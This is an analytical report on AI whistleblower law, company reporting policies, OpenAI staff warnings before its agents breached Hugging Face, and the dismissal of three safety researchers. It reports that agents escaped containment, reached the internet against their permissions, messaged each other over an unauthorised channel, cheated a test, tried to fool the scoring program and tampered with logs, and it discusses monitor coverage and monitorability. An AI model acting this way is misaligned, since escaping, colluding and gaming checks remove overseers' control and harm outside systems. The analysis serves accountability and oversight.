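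The directive protects current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. They must have learned of the breach through their work, and EU law must govern their contracts, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). A tester employed by OpenAI in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but she probably cannot use the directive against the company if it dismisses her.

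The report must concern a breach of the law. One example on artificialintelligenceact.eu is an employee who reports that a model with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most powerful models, has inadequate cybersecurity. Developers must also evaluate these models. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, so a tester could report before the release that she expected the evaluation to fall short of the act's requirements. She would still have to connect her complaint to a legal duty, and a general feeling that the schedule was too tight might not be enough.

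She could report to her employer, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the most capable models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer anonymously report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. The office aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done, so a report about next month's launch might not get an answer in time. The directive protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an authority has failed to act on an earlier report.

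Whistleblowers seek remedies in national courts. Member states must forbid retaliation and make compensation available, and an employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had a justified reason other than the whistleblowing. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect relatives. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

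The United States has no comparable federal law for private AI companies. Its Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger only when they come from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model would break out of its test environment, as one did in 2026, and warned the government.

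Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. His office argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged people from informing the government. The bill would protect current and former employees who told the federal government or their company about security vulnerabilities in AI systems or about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and companies could not use a contract signed in advance to force them into private arbitration.

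Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed the bill in mid-2026 as still before a Senate committee, with six cosponsors. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Congress had passed neither version by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Under either version, the tester would not have to meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but she would still have to describe a specific danger.

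### What the companies have published

Company policies can protect more kinds of doubt than the law does, if employees can rely on them. The table shows what five companies had published by January 2026. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, compiled much of this information. Its co-leader, Karl Koch, is one of the three writers who urged Congress to act.

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which gave individual features of each company's policy up to 10 points each. They date from November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

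| Company | Published policy on reporting AI safety concerns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024; longer version in January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Partial, since December 2025 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 4.9 |
| Meta | None | 2.2 |
| xAI | None | 1.0 |

Google's score is the highest even though it had not published a dedicated whistleblowing policy. Google and Meta do publish general codes of conduct, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to them. The institute also used companies' survey answers, which are hard for outsiders to check. In another part of the survey, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private.

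Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The code lists publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, but doesn't strictly require it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) would cover the tester who wanted more time. It encourages staff to raise any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm, and its examples include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She could report anonymously, and the company's compliance team could take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The team's task is to check whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. That is close to what an overseer needs, though if the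 team is satisfied on both points, it can leave the decision alone.

The policy promises to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. It forbids retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A manager who disliked a warning could therefore express that in a performance review, and the employee would have to show that the review was not honest.

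AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but finds no commitment to several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice. More fundamentally, a company's promise not to retaliate usually gives employees no right they can enforce in court, and American technology companies generally reserve the right to dismiss staff at any time.

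Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. A complaint about a schedule would count only if the schedule broke the safety rules. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Under the October 2024 rules, the officer also shared the decision on deployment, so a tester who objected to a launch might have to send her report to one of the people who had approved it. Anthropic does commit to internal and external reviews of how well the policy works, a commitment that AIWI says no other frontier company had publicly made.

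AIWI advises employees to consult a lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites SEC figures in which 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their organisation. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers start there anyway, including 75 percent of those in successful SEC cases, by AIWI's own figure. But an employee who saw only the 95 percent figure might decide to say nothing to her company.

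Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. It also reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI asked companies to publish their policies.

OpenAI's policy also lists conduct that can get an employee into trouble, such as using unapproved communication channels, mishandling restricted data and leaking to the media. A company needs rules like these, but they give it grounds to punish the way someone raised a concern, whatever it thinks of the concern itself. It can then be very hard to tell whether the company was punishing the concern or the way it was raised. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment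 to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the company blames mishandled information and the researchers blame their outspokenness.

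## The warnings OpenAI staff gave before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees emailed their top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

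The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of the story. The case is directly relevant to doubt about schedules because the executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason.

### What the emails establish

Reporters at the Times viewed messages in which the employees described their worry, so this part of the story does not depend on anyone's memory. The reporters write of "exchanges" between employees and executives, which suggests that they also saw the executives' replies, but they do not say so. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the workers, whom the Times did not name because they had no permission to speak publicly. These workers may not have known about everything the company did.

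According to the Times, the executives ignored the employees. If the reported reply is accurate, "overruled" is a better word, because the executives apparently understood the employees' doubt and replied by citing a release date.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company took every safety report and concern seriously, had dedicated channels for raising them, and acted at once when outside researchers reported a vulnerability. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. His statements do not contradict the emails or explain the executives' answer.

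Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made most day-to-day security decisions. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. Neither Business Standard nor 杨 names the executives who received the emails, so Altman and the board may not have known about the warning.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that employees had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some had begun raising them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

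Their main worry was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain OpenAI's secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had made the same argument to board members. This is a different problem from unmonitored tests, but the Reuters account makes the Times story more plausible because both describe leaders who heard a warning and put speed first. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had since begun to change its approach to security.

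### The signals OpenAI missed

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sequence below comes from both. The "agents" in it are copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer.

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised channel for messages between agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
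- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had compromised it. They took it offline and added protections.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
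- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **17 July:** Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they connected the company's models to the breach. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

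By 27 June, both the internal team and the on-call staff had seen agents messaging each other when they were not supposed to. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about this channel or understand its significance. They therefore decided how to respond to a serious compromise without facts that lower-level staff already had.

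OpenAI has not explained why the information stopped there. There is no sign that anyone was afraid to pass it on. Perhaps the team in May thought the episode was a minor fault, or assumed that somebody else was dealing with it. The on-call staff may have had a good reason for letting the test continue, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider cannot tell whether the staff made a reasonable misjudgement, were careless, or were under pressure to keep to a schedule.

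OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have". The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI admitted, which was only that it could have responded sooner.

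The signals OpenAI acknowledged in August did not include the two employees' emails. OpenAI also left the emails out of its 31 August reply to members of Congress, according to a later letter from twenty House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The legislators cited the Times as their source for the warnings. OpenAI may not have considered the emails relevant to what the members of Congress had asked, but an overseer trying to understand the breach would have wanted to know about them.

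### Would heeding the emails have prevented the breach?

OpenAI's own account supports the employees' main point. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

OpenAI weakened other safeguards in those tests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do in a cyberattack, and filters that block dangerous activity would have hidden that. But this is a poor reason to leave out monitors, which can alert staff without interfering with the model.

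Earlier notice would have been valuable, because the alert that exposed the breach came eight days after agents began breaking into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI wrote that the monitors it was then using would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got in. Constantin reports that at the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the events.

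Both figures are for newer monitors than those available to OpenAI when the employees wrote. For its reviews of the incident, OpenAI had also used its findings to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches a known breach in a replay might miss an unfamiliar one, and the 30-hour figure doesn't measure how many false alarms staff would face on an ordinary day.

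Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test run. They might have made the same decision in July with 30 hours' notice.

The employees may have been worried about earlier models than the one that did most of the damage. That model came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June, and the Times places the emails "months before" the breach. The employees' complaint about testing could apply just as well to later models, however. OpenAI also never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so the executives' argument about release dates may have concerned other models, perhaps including GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach.

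Monitoring would not have removed every cause. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's silencing clause, told the Times that careless training had made the company's models prone to such behaviour, but that other AI companies were not much better. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

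An investigator would need the full emails with their dates, the executives' replies, and an estimate of how long the extra monitoring would have delayed a release to settle the question. Knowing how many other warnings the executives received would also help. These two emails became news because a breach followed, and newspapers rarely report warnings that no harm follows. If OpenAI's executives were as used to false alarms as the readers of Reinhard Gehlen's forecasts, their answer was less careless than it now looks.

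If OpenAI had monitored the tests, it would probably have learned of the problem sooner and had a fair chance to limit the damage. The available evidence cannot show that monitoring would have prevented the breach.

### A warning overruled

None of these accounts describes OpenAI dismissing, demoting or reprimanding the two employees for their emails. The two may have suffered in ways they chose not to describe, since details could identify them, but there is no evidence of this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could raise safety concerns openly until the company dismissed the three of them in the autumn.

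Punishment explains little about this case, because the employees spoke up and the executives had the information. In that respect the case resembles Heinz Guderian's warning to Hitler in January 1945, though nobody at OpenAI faced a comparable threat.

The reply could still have discouraged later warnings. According to Reuters, some staff had already concluded that management had other priorities, though others evidently kept raising concerns. By September the two employees were talking to a newspaper, which suggests that they no longer thought the company's own channels were enough. Legislators and the public learned of the warning from the newspaper only after the breach.

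### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test on 20 July. Five days later, it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible for the breach. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for further measures, the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

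Some of the new rules directly address the employees' complaints. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Severe alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

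These measures take a lot of resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one estimate of how much compute the executives would have given up by agreeing to monitor everything, though the employees may have asked for much less. But overruling the employees did not prevent delays. OpenAI wrote that its response to the breach had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

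Outside observers mostly welcomed the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, saw it as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also thought its strength and duration would depend on market pressure, which had apparently determined the response to the emails as well.

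The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates this to 20 September and reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described stronger containment and announced that frontier training was resuming. This second pause followed a different incident from the Hugging Face breach and began nine days before the Times published its story, so the story cannot have caused it.

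On 28 September, the day before the story appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

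In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use by staff, and release to customers. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

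Reviews of this kind could help an employee whose only complaint is that the company does not know enough yet. The executives who answered the emails were able to let the tests go ahead because nobody had shown them a specific danger. If a model needs a safety case to move to the next stage, somebody has to run any missing test or justify its absence. But if executives responsible for the release date also conduct the review, they could accept a weak case and overrule the doubt again, though they would probably leave a clearer record of it.

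OpenAI has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. The protocols cover discussions with employees, so an evaluator might hear a doubt that management has already rejected. But employees would have to speak frankly to outsiders, and only weeks earlier OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their contacts with an outsider.

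## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. The three researchers say the company's reasons were pretexts.

### What the three worked on

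Before they joined OpenAI, the three started a position paper on "chain of thought monitorability". A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A model is monitorable if people or other programs can read that text and catch the model planning something harmful. The paper's title called monitorability a "new and fragile" opportunity.

At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in models of the same class as Astra, which the company was preparing to release. Balesni had co-founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, where he was one of the first to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested. At OpenAI he was trying to get several companies to agree on limits that would keep them all from building models nobody could monitor. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. She helped run OpenAI's programme on safety cases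 and coined the word "pacing", which AI company staff later used in a public letter on slowing development.

Their work had made them pessimistic about their own industry's models. Korbak and colleagues write that monitorability is getting worse and that companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed much the same worry. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports that two days after one of his statements, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself described as harder to monitor.

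The case concerns what researchers whose job was to find reasons for doubt could tell outsiders. The three do not say in their letter that they had asked OpenAI to postpone Astra, so the case is not a clear example of a company punishing doubt about a schedule.

### The outside investigation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let outside evaluators examine its internal records of the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Korbak was their technical contact inside the company.

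They published 91 pages on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own technical report. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary on Redwood's website, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

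OpenAI had asked the evaluators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the signals OpenAI staff noticed in May and June, so the evaluators could not investigate why those signals had not reached the leaders who needed them. The evaluators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

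Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to the restriction. On 10 August he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI for information. On 2 September he called the company's answer "insufficient", complained that it had not released the logs the members had requested, and said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026).

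### The leak inquiry and the phones

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings during September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that lets people set messages to delete themselves. The company suspected the researchers of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs.

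The accounts differ on how many of the three had been in touch with Greenblatt. Free Press Journal reports that some of them had, while Constantin describes disappearing messages in "their" chats with him and doesn't exclude any of the three.

Greenblatt had been working inside OpenAI only weeks earlier, and Korbak's job was to communicate with the investigators, so some contact between them was normal. But permission to discuss the breach would not have covered Astra's design. An outsider can't judge the chats without knowing when they took place and what they were about, and neither side has made that public.

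The disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Many people use the setting for privacy, and somebody discussing a security breach has good reason not to leave copies on a phone. But once the messages are deleted, a company cannot check whether an employee has revealed a secret, and an innocent employee loses her best defence. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

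OpenAI had serious security worries at the time. According to Free Press Journal, authorities had recently arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Some employees had warned for years that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's secrets. A competitor or government that learned how Astra worked could use the information regardless of the leaker's motives. A company with these worries could reasonably want to question everyone who knew about the design and had frequent contact with outsiders.

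Asking to see personal phones could still discourage reporting that the law protects. An employee who has contacted a regulator or a lawyer may have those messages on their phone, and may fear that refusing to unlock it will look like guilt.

### The White House accord

While the security team was investigating the leak, OpenAI's leaders were promising outsiders more access. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. At the end of the month Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was that companies would work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Koch and his co-authors describe it as a system in which companies police themselves.

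Three writers who support whistleblowers say OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed. They argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Their argument goes a little too far, because a company can agree to admit evaluators on set terms without letting each employee decide what to tell them. Banks and hospitals, for example, open their records to auditors but forbid staff to give those records to outsiders on their own initiative.

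But the accord makes the case more important. Even an evaluator with a desk, a badge and access to a company's files needs employees to explain which files matter. Employees who are unsure what they may say have a reason to answer only what the evaluator asks.

### The dismissals

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's account from his social media posts. He says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and says nobody specified what he had said or when.

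According to Huo, Balesni learned in an exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broke the trust the company's work required. The researchers say they did not give the news to the media.

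### The researchers' case

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to share it widely with staff.

They deny being The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They also argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined Balesni's efforts to negotiate limits on models that nobody can monitor.

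On Korbak's contacts with METR, they write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing the rules while it went on. They say he made every effort to follow the rules as they stood, and that the evaluators would not have trusted the company without close communication. They also say Balesni was working with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

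Wang gave the most detailed explanation. She said an executive had given her access to an inbox so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her screen showed the executive's messages mixed with her own. She said she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

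The three also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. They say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them before they left, so they had no chance to respond.

If all this is accurate, OpenAI dismissed one employee for a mistake she reported herself and two others for work their managers knew about. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted it would not.

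But their account has gaps. The letter does not mention the phones or the Signal chats, which are central to the later press reports. Balesni's defence also confirms that he sent materials outside the company. He may have removed everything he thought was sensitive and still left in something that OpenAI wanted to protect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, had a similar disagreement with the company about a document.

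### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for violating clear policies. The company told NPR that each of them had broken its rules more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

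Two days earlier, a research leader whom OpenAI did not name had sent staff a memo about the case. The writer agreed "strongly" with the three researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, keep frontier models monitorable and support open discussion with other safety researchers. The writer added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI's later conduct offers some support for its statement, although a company can easily agree with its critics after it has dismissed them. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. On 16 November it named METR among the first evaluators that would work inside the company, which would have been odd if it had wanted to punish contact with METR in general.

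There is also a good argument for applying the rules strictly to safety researchers. They know some of a company's most valuable secrets, including how its models fail, and their sense of purpose may make them more willing to share those secrets with outsiders they trust. If OpenAI excused every well-meant breach, it could protect few of its secrets. The company may also be unable to tell the public what the three disclosed without disclosing it again.

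Even then, OpenAI could give the three researchers its reasons in writing, or show the evidence to an independent lawyer. Its explanations are also hard to reconcile with Korbak's account. He says the company cited his communication with METR, but Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. OpenAI told NPR that the problem went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it.

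### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman again. They described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. In doing so they adopted much of the researchers' side of the dispute, although Constantin notes that the letter also includes OpenAI's denial.

The members asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also set out eleven groups of questions, to be answered by 13 November. Several could help to resolve the dispute:

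- What did the three share, and with whom?
- Why did that justify dismissal?
- Has OpenAI fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies?

They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place, though the company had announced six days earlier that it was resuming frontier training.

By early December, neither OpenAI nor the members appeared to have published a reply, and there were no prominent reports of a lawsuit by the three researchers. That doesn't rule out a reply or a lawsuit, since a company can answer Congress privately and former employees can negotiate or complain to a regulator without telling the press. OpenAI could also decline to answer, because a letter from individual members is a request.

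### Telling retaliation from enforcement

An employer that wants to punish someone for raising a concern can cite a real breach of the rules. An investigator would therefore have to ask both whether the three researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for the same breach.

| Evidence | How it would help | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons from the time of dismissal | A company cannot easily change them later | Korbak says he received nothing in writing |
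| The rules, with the dates they took effect | They would show whether OpenAI had forbidden the conduct when it happened | OpenAI calls the rules clear; the three say some were still changing |
| The messages and documents | They would show whether secrets left the company | Neither side has published them, and some messages may no longer exist |
| Penalties for comparable breaches | Equal penalties for staff who had raised no concerns would suggest ordinary enforcement | Very little |
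| The date OpenAI learned of each breach | A long delay before punishment would suggest another motive | Only the rough timing of the leak inquiry |

The publicly known timing mostly fits OpenAI's account. The article about Astra appeared on 1 September, the security team inspected phones that month, and the dismissals followed on 1 October. METR and Redwood had published their findings five weeks before the dismissals, so there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to stop their report. But even if the inquiry began for a good reason, it may not have found the source of the leak, and managers might then have used whatever else it turned up as a pretext for dismissing people they already found troublesome.

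Wang's dismissal is the best test of this, because her explanation depends on facts that OpenAI can check. The IT department should have a record of her requests, and the executive should have her message. If those records support her and OpenAI took no action until the leak inquiry, it would be hard to believe that the email was the real reason for her dismissal. If they show that she opened several messages or waited to report them, the company's case would be much stronger.

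Aschenbrenner's dismissal is the nearest public precedent, but it gives neither side much support. It suggests that OpenAI had punished unauthorised sharing before, though he had also complained to the board about security, so his case could equally be part of a pattern of retaliation. A more useful comparison would be the case of an engineer who had never criticised the company and sent similar material to a friend at another firm.

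The available evidence shows that OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, but not that the three researchers caused it or that the company would have treated other employees the same way.

A court might never decide these questions. California's SB 53 does not cover conversations with an outside evaluator, so Korbak and Balesni would need to show that OpenAI punished them for something they said inside the company or to the government.

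### Reports of fear

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals and the company's messages about them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They blame the uncertainty as much as the severity of the punishment. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, the remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. Wang was blunter in a post to people still at OpenAI, warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

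They may well be right. Three safety employees lost their jobs on the same day, two of them after frequent contact with people outside the company, and their colleagues heard conflicting explanations. A cautious employee could stop answering an evaluator's messages without deciding which explanation is true. Even if OpenAI acted properly, it could have caused this reaction by explaining so little.

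So far, though, nobody appears to have measured the reported chilling effect. The reports come mainly from the three researchers, who were no longer at the company and had an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. Their accounts include no figures and no specific example of a warning that a colleague withheld.

OpenAI could learn more than it has published by comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after 1 October. However, a fall might also mean that the stricter monitoring it introduced in August had removed some of their worries. An anonymous survey would be better, especially if an outside organisation ran it and asked employees whether they had avoided talking to an evaluator because of what happened to Korbak.

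## AI company staff who voiced doubt in public, and those who resigned

Many AI company employees have published gloomier views than any in the letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, using their own names and while still working at those companies. These publications are the best evidence against the claim that the companies suppress pessimism.

### More than a thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which models could advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the work. An early version listed 1,171 signatories,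 and by 2 August the software developer Willison (2026) had quoted a count of 1,324.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some of the personal comments were more pessimistic than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to be the only one to leave.

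But signing was a fairly safe way to express doubt. Anthropic staff could see their chief executive's name on the list. The signatories addressed the government, asked nothing of their employers, and mentioned no specific model, test or release date. A manager could sign the letter one day and refuse a tester two more weeks the next without contradicting himself, because the letter's premise is that no company can be expected to slow down alone.

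The letter's website does not record what happened to the signatories, so it does not show whether any of them suffered for signing. Executives who had signed would have found it awkward to punish someone for doing the same. A harder test of a company's tolerance for dissent would be how it treated an employee who cited the letter while objecting to a particular launch.

### A safety leader without a plan

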